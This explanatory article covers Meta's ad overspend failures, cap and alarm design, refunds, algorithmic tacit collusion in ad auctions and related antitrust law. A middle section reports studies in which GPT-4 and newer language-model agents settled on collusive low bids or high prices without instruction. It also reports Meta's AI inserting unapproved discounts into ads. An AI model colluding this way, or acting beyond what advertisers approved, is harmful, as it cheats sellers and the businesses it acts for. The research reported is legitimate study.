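Ad buyers spotted the spending spike in their accounts, paused their campaigns and discussed it on Twitter. Yoni Levy, a Meta manager, replied there that engineers were working on it. According to MediaPost's *System Glitch Causes Significant Facebook Advertising Overspend*, Meta marked the problem as resolved at 7:40 p.m. Eastern, almost 16 hours after the start time it had given. Social Media Today (2023) reported that the fix came about two hours later than that.

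Advertisers who were not on Twitter could easily have missed this. By Wednesday, Meta had not notified the owners of affected accounts, according to AdExchanger's *Meta Has Lost The Pulse Of Its Customer Base*. One ecommerce buyer reached three Meta representatives, and two of them seemed to be hearing about the problem for the first time.

### What Meta confirmed about the cause

Meta's public explanation was short. In Gizmodo's *Facebook's Ad System Went Nuts and Ripped Off Customers*, a Meta spokesperson said a technical issue had caused "some miscalibration" in campaigns optimised for certain sales objectives, which made them spend faster and at more variable cost. Search Engine Land's *A catastrophic Meta bug caused overspending, higher-than-average CPA's* quotes a statement posted in a group for advertisers, in which Meta called the root cause "a problem with an automated system".

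Meta's sales representatives gave some advertisers a more specific explanation. Four advertisers told AdExchanger that representatives had traced the fault, at least in part, to web-to-app optimisation, one of a group of machine-learning products that gave Meta more control over targeting and bidding. Meta had been using emails and prompts in advertisers' accounts to urge them to turn it on.

AdExchanger also reported that Meta's system had stopped applying cost caps. Meta did not publicly confirm this, and MediaPost, in an article that draws on CNBC's reporting, stated that the fault had not affected companies with cost caps. Perhaps the caps worked in some accounts and failed in others. The $60,000 account got almost no site traffic and no conversions, so a working cost cap should have stopped its spending much earlier.

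"Miscalibration" may mean that the model overestimated the chance of a sale, which an autobidder uses to set its bids. Suppose that before dawn a click on the shoe retailer's ad has a 0.5% chance of leading to a sale, but the model predicts 5%. With a $20 target, the autobidder should bid $0.10 but bids $1.00. If the model were wrong about this retailer alone, this would do little harm in a second-price auction, because the retailer would still pay only the $0.10 or so that its rivals bid. If the model made the same mistake for every retailer, they would all bid $1.00 and the winner would pay that amount. Varos's chief executive, Yarden Shaked, called the actual event a "bidding war for nothing".

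The same error would also let a campaign exceed a cost cap. The retailer spends $1,000 on 1,000 clicks. The model predicts 50 sales from them, at an advertising cost of $20 each, which is exactly on target. The clicks produce only five sales, at $200 each, but the autobidder can't detect the shortfall until customers have had time to buy. Meta has not published enough to show whether its system failed this way or stopped checking the caps.

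### Why the budget caps allowed it

Advertisers had deliberately set their daily budget caps very high so that their ads would keep running if demand jumped. AdExchanger gave the example of a bedding company whose pillowcases a celebrity praises on television. The budget cap was a sum advertisers would be uncomfortable spending even on a profitable day, and it could be 10 to 20 times what they would budget for the day. They relied on the cost cap to limit ordinary spending, since few people will buy at a low advertising cost on any given day.

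With both caps working, a day's spending *S* obeys

$$S \le \min\{\,C \times N,\;\; 1.25 \times B\,\},$$

where *C* is the cost cap, *N* is the number of sales available at that average cost, *B* is the daily budget cap, and 1.25 reflects the 25% overdelivery that Meta then allowed. The advertiser who lost $60,000 had a budget cap of $50,000. Suppose the cost cap was $20.80 per sale, a figure AdExchanger uses as an illustration, and that an ordinary Sunday offered 120 sales at that price. The first limit comes to about $2,500 and the second to $62,500. Once the cost cap fails, only the second remains, and the system can spend 25 times as much as usual without breaking it.

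Meta could therefore say that it had kept to its rules. Some advertisers complained that they had spent more than double their daily caps, and Search Engine Land reported spending of up to four times the daily budget. Meta told Gizmodo that it had no evidence of any campaign going more than 25% over. AdExchanger's two most detailed cases support Meta on this point. The $60,000 was 120% of the $50,000 cap, and a seller of homemade clothing with a $10,000 cap lost $12,500, or exactly 125%. Advertisers who reported larger multiples may have been comparing the bill with what they had planned to spend.

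The clothing seller normally spent $50 to $150 on a Sunday, so her cap was at least 67 times her usual Sunday spending. She had spent more than $5,000 in a day only a few times. She had followed Meta's suggestions, including the one to turn on the web-to-app tool.

AdExchanger argued that a failure of the budget caps would hardly have mattered, because working cost caps would still have limited spending to profitable sales. That is roughly right, and it explains why advertisers took so little care in setting their budget caps. But a limit set on the assumption that another limit works gives little protection when the other one fails. Meta's software also enforced both the budget caps and the cost caps.

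A loose spending cap may be worth the risk. Suppose an advertiser earns $10 on each sale after paying for the ads. On a day of exceptional demand, raising the cap from $5,000 to $50,000 lets the advertiser spend another $45,000 at $20.80 per sale, for about 2,160 extra sales and $21,600 in profit. If the cost cap fails, the higher spending cap could add $56,250 in losses. Ignoring refunds, the higher cap pays off only if exceptional days are at least 2.6 times as common as failures. An advertiser with someone watching orders can get much of the benefit without the constant risk by keeping the cap at $5,000 and raising it by hand when orders surge.

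The exposure has grown since 2023. With Meta's newer 75% allowance, a $50,000 cap permits $87,500 in a day.

### What would have stopped the spending sooner

The $50,000 advertiser already had a sensible alarm threshold, but he was going to check spending against it only once a day. He told AdExchanger that if Monday's report had shown $5,000 of spending on Sunday, the company would have looked into it. If the spending began at 4 a.m. and reached $60,000 by 9 a.m. in his time zone, it averaged $200 a minute. At that rate, it would have passed $5,000 in about 25 minutes.

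Software that checked the account every 15 minutes and paused it at $5,000 would have limited the loss to about $8,000, since at most another $3,000 could be spent before the next check. This assumes that the recorded spending was up to date. Meta said during the incident that its reporting still showed actual spending, so the software would probably have had the data it needed.

An alarm based on missing sales could react even earlier. If sales normally cost $20.80 each and arrive independently, the chance of seeing none after spending *s* dollars is

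$$P(\text{no sales}) = e^{-s/20.8}.$$

After $100 this is about 0.8%, and after $200 it is about 1 in 15,000. At $200 a minute, the advertiser would have reached that point in one minute. In practice the alarm needs a longer delay, because people often buy hours after they click. Site visits are a quicker signal, since a visitor normally arrives within seconds of clicking, and the advertiser can count visits without relying on the platform. On the day of the failure, Triple Whale saw spending jump while the clicks its own tracking recorded stayed flat.

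This kind of alarm helps small sellers less. If the clothing seller's ads usually bring one sale for every $200, she would have to spend $1,000 without a sale before the chance of that happening through ordinary bad luck fell below 1%. That is several days of her normal spending, though still far less than $12,500.

An hourly limit needs no sales data. The $50,000 advertiser spent about $100 an hour on average, so a limit of $1,000 an hour would have left room for busy periods and held the loss to about $5,000 by 9 a.m. It would also have capped his spending at $24,000 a day, so he would have had to lift it to use his full budget on an exceptional day. If the platform enforces the hourly limit with the same software that enforces the cost cap, one fault may disable both.

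An alarm that only sends a message is little use before dawn on a Sunday, when it may go unread. Triple Whale advised advertisers that "failsafes are imperative" and recommended automatic rules and anomaly detection. It sells both, but the advice fits what happened. An automatic stop could shut off ads on the best sales day of the year, but a rule that pauses a campaign only when spending is high and sales are low largely avoids this. Such a rule does the same job as a cost cap, but with data and software outside the platform. The pause still has to go through the platform. Pausing seems to have kept working on 23 April, since ad buyers used it and Meta later told them to unpause.

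Meta was in the best position to notice the failure because it could compare prices across all its advertisers. A doubling of CPMs in a third of accounts, at an hour when few people are buying, is much easier to recognise as a fault than a spike in one account. Curt Maly, a contributor to Search Engine Land, was surprised that the problem was worldwide, because Meta typically tries new automation on small groups first. Meta did not say whether a software change had caused the failure. If one had, a trial on a small group with an automatic halt could have limited the damage.

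### Later failures

On 14 February 2024, RC Williams, co-founder of the marketing agency 1-800-D2C, found that Meta had spent about 75% of two clients' daily budgets within a couple of hours. Both clients were using Advantage+ shopping campaigns, which automate most of the work of buying ads for online shops. The cost per thousand showings had risen from under $28 to roughly $250, and the ads earned almost nothing, according to The Verge's *Meta's 'set it and forget it' AI ad tools are misfiring* (2024). At the higher price, $1,000 bought about 4,000 showings instead of more than 35,000.

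Williams told The Verge that Advantage+ overspent repeatedly in the following weeks and ignored the agency's cost caps. Meta had acknowledged a bug on 14 February but did not explain it to him. In April a spokesperson said Meta had fixed a "few technical issues" and the system was working as expected for the "vast majority" of advertisers.

The evidence for a lasting fault is weaker than the evidence for the February failure. Other agencies and businesses complained to The Verge of high prices and poor results. But ad prices were rising across the industry, and advertisers can mistake a weak campaign for a broken one. Meta's finance chief said that month that one Advantage+ tool had cut the cost per click or per objective by 28%. Williams's agency went back to setting up its Meta campaigns by hand, which took an extra 10 to 20 minutes.

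Advertisers reported fast spending again in the 2025 holiday season. Ten of them, speaking anonymously in AdExchanger's *Meta's Ad Platform Is Going Haywire In Time For The Holidays (Again)* (2025), said Meta's system used up their entire daily budgets, and sometimes 150% of them or more, in the first hour of the day, often between 1 and 2 a.m. That left no money for when their customers were awake and shopping. Meta told AdExchanger that it had fixed a few bugs and saw no further concerning trends, but six of the advertisers said major new problems had continued through that Friday.

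Spending 150% of a daily budget in one hour would not have broken Meta's new limit, which allows spending up to 75% over the daily budget. A daily cap, hard or soft, doesn't limit how fast the money is spent within the day.

Three of the advertisers who complained in 2025 said their CPMs had fallen from the usual $30 to $60 to around $10, with ads shown to people who rarely bought anything. An alarm for high CPMs would have caught the problems in April 2023 and February 2024 but missed this one, while an alarm for spending without sales would have caught all three.

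Other failures cost advertisers money outside their ad budgets. During the same season, agency head David Herrmann posted that Meta's AI had advertised a 100% discount because the account contained codes for sending free gifts. A year later, *Meta's AI ads included unapproved discounts* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that Meta's tools had posted discount offers even where advertisers had turned promotions off. If the shoe retailer's ads offer an unapproved 20% off a $100 pair of boots, each sale costs it another $20, as much as its whole advertising target. The retailer's ad spending would look normal, and neither a budget cap nor a cost cap would limit the loss. Meta's new terms make advertisers solely responsible for its AI's edits to their ads (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk*).

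### Who paid while Meta decided on refunds

After the April 2023 failure, Meta left advertisers to claim their money back. It told Gizmodo that it would follow its "normal refund process", and on 2 May it announced that "some ad accounts" would receive compensation. Each advertiser had to isolate the disputed spending and document weeks of normal spending and returns for comparison. Agencies with a contact at Meta had a large advantage. Six agency executives told AdExchanger that Meta had led them to expect half to two-thirds of the day's spending back, probably as ad credit.

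The clothing seller submitted a claim with little information beyond the amount she had lost, and Meta rejected it within days. She still expected compensation eventually, but in the meantime she was borrowing on a line of credit to cover a $12,000 shortfall.

Some advertisers began receiving refunds on 12 May, 19 days after the failure. The amounts were inconsistent and many small advertisers were still waiting, according to Search Engine Land's *Meta starts refunding advertisers for overspending glitch*, which cites Bloomberg's reporting. By then Meta had apologised for the inconvenience. An outage in early 2024, covered in Search Engine Land's *Meta apologizes after ad error causes campaigns to overspend by 'thousands'*, may have been the one that caused Williams's Valentine's Day losses. Advertisers again had to apply for refunds, with no guarantee of receiving them.

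| Episode | How advertisers sought redress | What they received or expected | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Individual claims with records of past results | Half to two-thirds, probably in ad credits, according to agency executives | From 19 days, with many waiting longer |
| 14 February 2024, one agency | Repeated requests to Meta | A refund of unstated size | Almost a month |
| Early 2024 outage | Individual claims | No guarantee; one marketer reported a credit of about $80 after losing $6,000 | Four to eight weeks expected |
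| Holiday season 2025 | Complaints to Meta, often without reaching a person | Ad credits for large brands, little for small ones | Not reported |

In each case the advertiser covered the shortfall until Meta paid, if it paid at all. AdExchanger compared the 2023 losses to an interest-free loan to Meta. An ad credit is worth less to a small business than to a large one. The advertiser who lost $60,000 might use a $35,000 credit in two weeks by spending $2,500 a day. The clothing seller, spending $100 a day, would need four months to use $12,000 in credit, and she couldn't use it to repay her lender.

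Most of the disputed spending in 2023 was within Meta's published limits, so even automatic credits like Google's would have returned very little of it. Advertisers were asking for refunds because the ads were badly bought, and judging that requires deciding what a properly working system would have spent. In 2025, advertisers told AdExchanger that reimbursement was nearly impossible because Meta had shown the ads.

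Meta handled a clearer error differently in 2017, when it was still called Facebook. It found a bug affecting charges for video carousel ads and announced refunds itself, according to Fortune's *Facebook to Reimburse Some Advertisers After Overcharging* (2017).

Meta's advertising bugs do not always benefit the company, though Pixel Envy's *Yet Another Bug in Facebook Ads* called it "strange" that they so often do. AdExchanger noted that in November 2022 many advertisers ran into bugs that kept them from increasing their spending, which presumably cost Meta revenue. Whatever causes the bugs, a slow refund process is enough to weaken Meta's incentive to prevent overspending.

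Advertisers can also sue, though it can take many years. In April 2025 the gym company Iron Tribe Fitness brought a proposed class action over Facebook's auction prices from 2013 until at least 2017. It alleges that Facebook promised a form of second-price auction but used a "blended price" system that overcharged advertisers by $4 billion, according to MediaPost's *Meta Must Face Claims It Overcharged Advertisers*. A federal judge in California dismissed the suit in October 2025 but let the company amend it, Law360 reported. In May 2026 the judge allowed a breach-of-contract claim to proceed, citing "ambiguity" in Meta's agreements, Eslinger reported in *Meta Must Face Contract Claim In Facebook Ad Pricing Suit* (2026).

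## Automated bidders that keep prices low without an agreement

Meta's failures made advertisers pay too much for ads. Automated bidders can also settle into paying too little, which loses money for the seller of the ad space. The seller may be the platform itself or a publisher, such as a news site that sells its space through an exchange. If the shoe retailer and its main rival both pay $0.10 for clicks worth $0.40, both gain, and the site that showed the ads earns a quarter of what it could have. Shoppers don't pay more because of the low bids, whereas they would if shops kept their prices high.

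Economists call it tacit collusion when prices stay away from the competitive level without an agreement between the parties. The term also covers bidders that keep no record of their rivals' actions and cannot plan with them, even though it suggests intent.

### Two learning bidders and one ad slot

Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, simulated two bidders that repeatedly compete for the same ad slot, which is worth 1 to each bidder every time. They can bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and ties are broken at random. Standard theory for a single auction predicts that both will bid 0.95 under either first-price or second-price rules. At almost any lower shared bid, either bidder could earn more by bidding one step higher.

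Both bidders used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. The bidder keeps a score, *Q*, for each of its 19 possible bids, which estimates the profit it will make from now on if it bids that amount next. It nearly always bids the amount with the highest score. Now and then it tries an amount at random, in up to 2.5% of auctions at the start and more and more rarely after that. Once the auction is over, it updates the score of the bid *b* that it has just made:

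$$Q_{\text{new}}(b) = 0.95\,Q_{\text{old}}(b) + 0.05\,\big[\,r + 0.99\,\max Q_{\text{old}}\,\big].$$

Here *r* is the profit from this auction, which is 1 minus the price for a win and zero for a loss. The 0.05 sets how quickly new results replace old ones. The 0.99 sets how much weight later auctions get, which gives the bidder a horizon of roughly 100 auctions.

If both bidders bid 0.30 in a first-price auction, each wins half the time and earns 0.70 per win, for an average of 0.35 per auction. The score for 0.30 then settles near 35, which is 0.35 times 100. A win raises it to about 35.02 and a loss lowers it to about 34.98.

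Banchio and Skrzypacz ran 1,000 simulations under each pricing rule, with a million auctions in each. In second-price auctions, both bidders ended at 0.95 and the seller earned 0.95 per auction. In first-price auctions, the seller earned 0.24 on average, about three-quarters less. The two bidders always ended on equal bids, but the level of those bids varied widely from one simulation to the next.

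Bids in the first-price auction go up as well as down. Suppose the shoe retailer and a rival have both been bidding 0.30, and the retailer tries 0.35. It wins and earns 0.65, almost twice its average at 0.30. After a few trials, 0.35 has the higher score and becomes the retailer's normal bid. The rival now loses every auction at 0.30, so its score for that bid falls and it starts trying other amounts. When it tries 0.35, it wins half the auctions again.

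Both bidders are now worse off, because half of 0.65 is 0.325. Their scores for 0.35 sink towards 32.5. The retailer's score for 0.30 is still near 35, because it last used that bid when the rival was also bidding 0.30. So the retailer goes back to 0.30. If the rival comes down at about the same time, the low price returns. With luck in their random trials, the two may drop even lower.

Second-price auctions don't push bids down in this way. If the rival bids 0.30, the retailer wins and pays 0.30 whether it bids 0.35 or 0.95, so it has no reason to lower its bid to just above the rival's. When the losing rival looks for a bid that wins, the two bids meet again at a higher level. They climb until they reach 0.95.

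Banchio and Skrzypacz tested three other explanations for the gap. The first was that a second-price auction is easier to learn, because one bid is best whatever the rival does. They tried rules under which the winner paid a mixture of the two bids, so that no bid was always best, and mixtures close to second-price still produced competitive bidding. The second was that first-price learners seldom find a profitable higher bid, since bidding 0.35 earns more than tying at 0.30 but bidding 0.80 does not. Limiting the random trials to one step up or down made little difference. The third was that second-price bidders never discover low prices. When the simulation started both bidders at 0.40, their bids still rose to the top of the range, provided they experimented enough. An artificial nudge towards lower bids during the trials did bring second-price bids down, which supports the account of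 a downward pull.

The textbook theory of tacit collusion would not have predicted the gap between the two formats. In that theory, bidders keep prices low by threatening to compete hard permanently if anyone raises their bid. On this grid of 19 bids, the threat works in first-price auctions if bidders value the next auction's profit at least 49% as much as today's. The threshold in second-price auctions is 51%, so the theory predicts almost the same behavior in both. But the Q-learners can't make threats, because they store only their 19 scores. An investigator who searched their logs for deliberate punishment would find none, even though the seller had lost three-quarters of its revenue.

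### Telling bidders what would have won

When Google moved its ad exchange to first-price auctions, it also began telling bidders after each auction the minimum bid that would have won. Banchio and Skrzypacz found that this information can stop automated bidders from keeping prices low.

With it, a bidder can work out what each of its 19 bids would have earned, and update all 19 scores after every auction. Suppose again that the retailer and its rival have moved from 0.30 to 0.35. The retailer can now calculate that a bid of 0.30 would have lost, so the score for 0.30 falls without the retailer trying it. It can also calculate that 0.40 would have won every auction and earned 0.60, compared with the 0.325 it earns now. The bids rise a step at a time and mostly stop at 0.90, because winning every auction at 0.95 earns 0.05, the same as winning half of them at 0.90.

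This remedy is easy for a seller to adopt because the seller doesn't have to prove anything about the bidders first. A minimum price did less in the simulations. With a floor of 0.20, bids rose somewhat but stayed well below the competitive level. A floor can even help bidders settle on the lowest price still allowed. Without one, they rarely reach 0.05 together, because a bid of 0.05 hardly ever wins while the rival is still bidding at random. When Banchio and Skrzypacz added bids that amounted to sitting out, the two bidders settled on 0.05 more often, and bids below a floor work the same way.

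Feedback helps only if the bidding software uses it to re-score its options. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that feedback could backfire with software that remembers recent bids, because such bidders could use it to check on each other and take turns winning.

### Language models as bidders

An agent built on a large language model can store recent bids and write itself a plan. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) mainly studied pairs of such agents that set prices for competing sellers, but they also ran an auction test in March 2024.

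In each run, two GPT-4 agents bid against each other in 300 first-price auctions for an item worth the same fixed amount to both. Before every bid, an agent received its own notes and the results of up to 100 recent auctions. The results included the lowest bid that would have won, as on Google's exchange. All the agents had instructions to maximise their user's long-run profit and to explore many strategies. In 12 runs, the prompt added that lower bids lead to lower payments and so to higher profits. In 12 others, it added that higher bids make winning more likely. Neither prompt suggested cooperating with the other bidder.

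That one clause changed the seller's revenue by more than a fifth. Agents reminded about low payments each earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value per auction, while agents reminded about winning each earned 0.6%. The two bidders' profits and the seller's revenue add up to the item's value, so the seller received about 77% of the value in the first case and about 99% in the second.

The GPT-4 agents bid low under the first prompt even though they had the feedback that made Q-learners compete. Fish and colleagues don't report any auctions run without this feedback, so it may still have helped. But a seller can't count on the feedback to restore full competition among language-model bidders.

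The auction test was small, and GPT-4 is now an old model. Fish and colleagues repeated only the pricing experiment with a newer model. In February 2026, two GPT-5.2 agents charged 1.79 on average in a market where the competitive price was 1.47 and a monopolist would have charged 1.92. That is about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, but the agents earned only about 43% of the extra profit a monopolist could have made. Related work by the same group found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in Claude and Gemini models.

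The pricing experiments also suggest why agents behave this way. The GPT-4 agents sometimes wrote in their notes that they should avoid a price war. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset finished runs to an earlier round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. A sentence recommending undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. The notes were therefore part of the cause, though erasing the agent's other notes each time may also have had an effect.

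*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) studies language-model agents in double auctions, where buyers and sellers both make offers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) studies them in markets that mix different models.

### Would deployed bidders behave this way?

Sceptics object that the Q-learners are too slow to matter. An advertiser that entered 10,000 comparable auctions a day would need 100 days to enter a million, and by then its budget, its rivals and its customers would have changed. Fish and colleagues reply that language models are already trained when they are deployed. In their tests, GPT-4 acting as a seller with no competitor found a price close to the best one within 100 rounds, and pairs of sellers were charging high prices well within 300.

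The results also depend on how the learner is built. Banchio and Skrzypacz started every score higher than any bid could earn, so that the bidders would try every bid before settling down. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) found that the low bids depend on those starting scores, which weakens the case for expecting the same prices from other software. Banchio and Skrzypacz did rule out the possibility that their bidders had just stopped experimenting too soon. In a run of 100 million auctions in which the bidders never stopped experimenting, first-price bids kept changing but stayed low most of the time.

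*Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) reports a wider set of simulations that bear more directly on the autobidders advertisers use. With basic Q-learners, the pricing rule hardly affected revenue, and the number of bidders mattered most. Second-price auctions earned more with learners that used information about each auction, but first-price auctions earned more with bidders that paced a budget. Many deployed autobidders use pacing multipliers, so the result for Q-learners may have little bearing on them.

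Most ad auctions also have more than two bidders. Banchio and Skrzypacz found that low prices were harder to sustain with three learning bidders, but low prices returned when the bidders looked about 1,000 auctions ahead instead of 100. When they added an outside bidder that bid at random to an auction with two learners, the learners mostly bid 0.60 or 0.65, between the most profitable shared bid of 0.50 and the fully competitive bid of 0.95. More competition therefore reduced the seller's loss but didn't eliminate it.

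In all these auction experiments, the item was worth the same to every learner in every round. Banchio and Skrzypacz call differences between bidders the most interesting open question. In the pricing experiments, Fish and colleagues paired an agent whose prompt mentioned undercutting with one whose prompt did not. Both still charged more than the competitive price, but the agent whose prompt mentioned undercutting made more money. This suggests that an advertiser with a passive bidder would have a reason to switch to a more aggressive one.

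Bidders that minimise regret should be less likely to keep prices low. Regret is how much more a bidder would have earned by making the best single bid every time. In the example where both bidders bid 0.30, each earns 0.35 per auction but would have earned 0.65 by always bidding 0.35, so its regret is at least 0.30 per auction. A bidder whose method drives regret towards zero therefore can't keep bidding 0.30 while its rival does the same.

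Such methods raise a different problem, which Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) analyse in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*. In their model, users tell a bidding agent what an item is worth to them. A user does best to tell the agent the truth in a first-price auction, whatever the other users do, but can gain by giving a false value in a second-price auction. This reverses the usual advice for human bidders. One reason is that an agent bound to lose a second-price auction has zero regret for any losing bid, so it may settle on almost any of them, and that bid sets the price the winner pays. They also cite data showing that bids in real ad auctions largely fit regret-minimising behaviour, which is some evidence against the Q-learning picture.

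### One agency bidding for rival advertisers

In real search auctions, economists have measured a loss to the platform from a more ordinary cause, competing advertisers hiring the same agency. Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta (2020) show in *Marketing Agencies and Collusive Bidding in Online Ad Auctions* how the agency can save its clients money by choosing their bids together, even if no client asks for this.

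The paper studies the auction format that Google and Microsoft's Bing used for search ads. The highest bidder gets the top slot, the next gets the second slot, and so on. For each click, an advertiser pays the bid of the advertiser just below it. In the paper's example, advertisers 1 through 5 value a click at $5, $4, $3, $2 and $1, respectively, and compete for four slots. An agency then takes over the bidding for advertisers 1 and 3.

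| Advertiser | Clicks | Price per click, separate bidding | Price per click, shared agency | Total saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (agency client) | 20 | $3.15 | $2.90 | $5 |
| 2 | 10 | $2.30 | $1.80 | $5 |
| 3 (agency client) | 5 | $1.60 | $1.60 | $0 |
| 4 | 2 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $0 |

The only bid change that matters is the agency's cut to advertiser 3's bid, from $2.30 to $1.80. Advertiser 3 keeps its slot and its price. The cut first benefits advertiser 2, which is not a client and now pays $1.80 a click instead of $2.30. But advertiser 2 then has less reason to want the top slot. Before the cut, it made ($4.00 − $2.30) × 10 = $17, and it bid $3.15 because the top slot would also have made it $17 at that price. Now it makes $22, which the top slot would match only at $2.90, so it lowers its bid to $2.90. The agency's other client pays the amount of advertiser 2's bid, so its price falls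 too. The platform's revenue falls from $96 to $86.

An outsider who saw only the bids could not detect this, because an independent advertiser would also bid $1.80 if a click were worth $2 to it. To detect it, the platform would have to know that advertiser 3 values a click at $3. Decarolis and colleagues show that an agency that doesn't care about being noticed can cost the platform more money and put ads in the wrong order.

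*From Mad Men to Maths Men* (Decarolis and Rovigatti, 2019) measured the effect using data on nearly 40 million Google keyword auctions, matched with a directory showing which agencies worked for about 6,000 of the largest online advertisers in the United States. Between 2014 and 2017, four agency networks handled about 70% of the search volume in the data.

Simply comparing markets with and without shared agencies would mislead. If a product became fashionable, more advertisers would bid on its keywords and Google's revenue would rise. Those advertisers might also all hire the agency that specialised in the product, so shared agencies would appear to raise Google's revenue. Decarolis and Rovigatti therefore used changes in the ownership of agencies. When the network WPP bought SHIFT Communications, an agency whose clients were active in 1,049 keyword markets, some advertisers' separate bidders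 came under one owner. WPP is unlikely to have bought the agency because of click prices in any one of those markets. The study covers 21 acquisitions and two sales of this kind.

Decarolis and Rovigatti measured concentration by adding up the squares of the agencies' market shares. If two agencies that each have 11% of a market merge, the measure rises by 22² − 11² − 11² = 242 points. The mergers raised it by 245 points on average, and they estimate that a rise of that size cut Google's revenue by 11.3%. Their figures without the merger method imply a fall of about 5%. Greater concentration was associated with lower prices per click, but not with fewer keywords or searches.

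The agencies could achieve this in several ways. They could lower one client's bid, as in the example, or divide the keywords so that clients stopped bidding on each other's brands. They could also show two clients' ads in different postcodes or at different times of day, so that the clients reached similar people without bidding against each other. After the network MDC bought the agency Forsman, their clients stopped sharing most of the keywords they had both been bidding on. After WPP bought SHIFT, most keywords stayed shared, so not every network used the same method.

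Decarolis and Rovigatti had no access to Google's accounts, so they based the 11.3% estimate on revenue they had themselves estimated from average click prices, search volumes and typical click rates. They describe it as a short-run effect that leaves out Google's later responses, which included changing minimum prices and reducing the number of ad slots. In its summary of the study, the American Economic Association mentions that platforms might also respond by offering bidding tools directly to advertisers, who could then bypass the agencies.

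The agency data show one firm coordinating the bids it controls. In tacit collusion, by contrast, separate bidders end up with low prices without an agreement. This has appeared in simulated auctions between Q-learners and between GPT-4 agents, but neither the simulations nor the agency data show that it has happened between separately run autobidders in a live ad market. There is live-market evidence on sellers' prices, including research cited by Banchio and Skrzypacz that found higher margins at petrol stations after they adopted pricing algorithms.

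### Shared algorithms in competition law

US antitrust law forbids agreements that restrain trade, but it generally allows firms to arrive at similar prices independently. It therefore largely doesn't cover tacit collusion between two self-taught bidders. Fish and colleagues quote the economist Timo Klein's warning that such cases may be very difficult to prosecute, because a business may not know what strategy its own algorithm has learned.

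Agencies that coordinate their clients' bids also face little legal risk. Decarolis and Rovigatti explain that an agency is a separate company that decides for itself how to bid, so its conduct would not break US or EU antitrust law unless advertisers had agreed to hire the same agency in order to fix prices or divide the market. Advertisers that make such deals directly can expect scrutiny. The US Federal Trade Commission challenged agreements under which 1-800 Contacts, an online seller of contact lenses, and at least 14 rivals restricted their bidding on one another's brand names. A federal appeals court overturned the Commission's decision in 2021.

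The leading recent case on shared pricing software concerns RealPage, a Texas company whose programs recommend rents to landlords. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) sets out the claim that RealPage and the landlords broke the law by agreeing to share confidential data and to use software that aligned their prices. The department could point to more than the rents themselves. According to the complaint, RealPage and the landlords knew what the software was for and described it with a phrase about a rising tide and ships. Competing landlords also discussed pricing at meetings that RealPage hosted, and the software had special rules that tended to push rents up.

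Newsday reported that RealPage agreed in November 2025 to a settlement that involved no damages or admission of wrongdoing and still needed a judge's approval. Under the proposed terms, RealPage's software could not use competitors' confidential data to calculate a landlord's rent, with narrow exceptions. RealPage could train its models on such data only if the data were at least 12 months old and didn't come from active leases. Landlords would have to be free to reject a recommended rent, and any landlord who wanted the software to accept recommendations automatically would have to set the conditions individually. A monitor would check compliance for three years.

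These terms bind only RealPage, and the Justice Department wrote that they rest on the facts of rental housing. But they suggest what a similar rule for ad bidding might look like. An agency's autobidder could learn from old results across all its clients, but could not use the sandal shop's current budget or conversion data to set the boot shop's bids. That would make deliberate coordination harder, but it would not affect the Q-learners, which ended up with low prices without sharing any data.

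California went further in October 2025 with *AB 325*, a law on pricing algorithms in general. It bans using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and coercing another business into adopting the price or commercial term that such an algorithm recommends. BillTrack50, a service that follows legislation, summarises the definition as any method that several parties use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices or terms. The law firm Pillsbury points out that the law also makes lawsuits easier to start, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action.

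A shared autobidder might fit that definition, since a bid is an offer of a price and the software may learn from many advertisers at once. To prove a violation, someone would still have to show that the advertisers had conspired, or that one business had forced another to accept the algorithm's bids. Two separate autobidders that had each learned to bid low would probably not count as a common algorithm.

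An investigator who suspected tacit collusion would also have to rule out innocent reasons for a low bid. Suppose a click is worth $0.40 to the shoe retailer and its autobidder offers $0.32. The autobidder may be stretching a small budget, or leaving itself a margin in a first-price auction. The investigator would need the autobidder's records of the predicted chance of a sale, the target, the remaining budget and the bids that would have won, and could use them to calculate the retailer's regret. If the retailer had money left over, and month after month would have earned more by bidding higher, then neither the budget nor an ordinary margin explains the low bids. Public data on bids can't settle this, as the agency example shows.

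High regret would still not prove an agreement. To prove one, the investigator would look for the kinds of evidence the Justice Department found at RealPage, such as contracts, sales material, meetings and flows of confidential data between competitors.

Asking a language-model agent whether it will collude is no help. Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, and it said it would not. Their method of resetting a run and changing the agent's notes is more useful, because it can show whether a particular instruction or plan caused the low bids. It works only if the advertiser has kept the prompts, notes, bidding history and access to the same model version.

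## Platforms that run both the auction and the bidder

When the shoe retailer buys search ads through Google's autobidder, Google predicts the chance of a sale, places the retailer's bid, sets the rules of the auction and collects the money. A platform that bids for its own customers earns more when they pay more, so it has an interest in higher prices, whereas an agency that bids for rival advertisers can lower prices at the platform's expense.

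Two US judges have ruled on how Google used its position in advertising, in decisions that cover auction changes advertisers could not see. A platform's interests can also differ from an advertiser's when the platform follows every rule.

### How Google raised the price of search ads

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads shown with search results. His opinion discusses what Google staff called "pricing knobs", settings that could raise auction prices even if no advertiser changed its bid.

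Google ranks search ads by a score that depends mainly on the bid and the predicted chance of a click. The winner pays the lowest price per click that would have kept it ahead of the runner-up. Suppose the shoe retailer and a rival both bid $1.00, and Google expects 10% of users to click on the retailer's ad and 5% to click on the rival's. The retailer could have won with any bid above $0.50, so it pays $0.50.

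The first knob, "squashing", shrinks the gap between the two predictions. If Google scores the rival's ad as though 7% of users would click on it, the retailer pays $0.70, which is 40% more than before, even though the bids and the real chances of a click have not changed.

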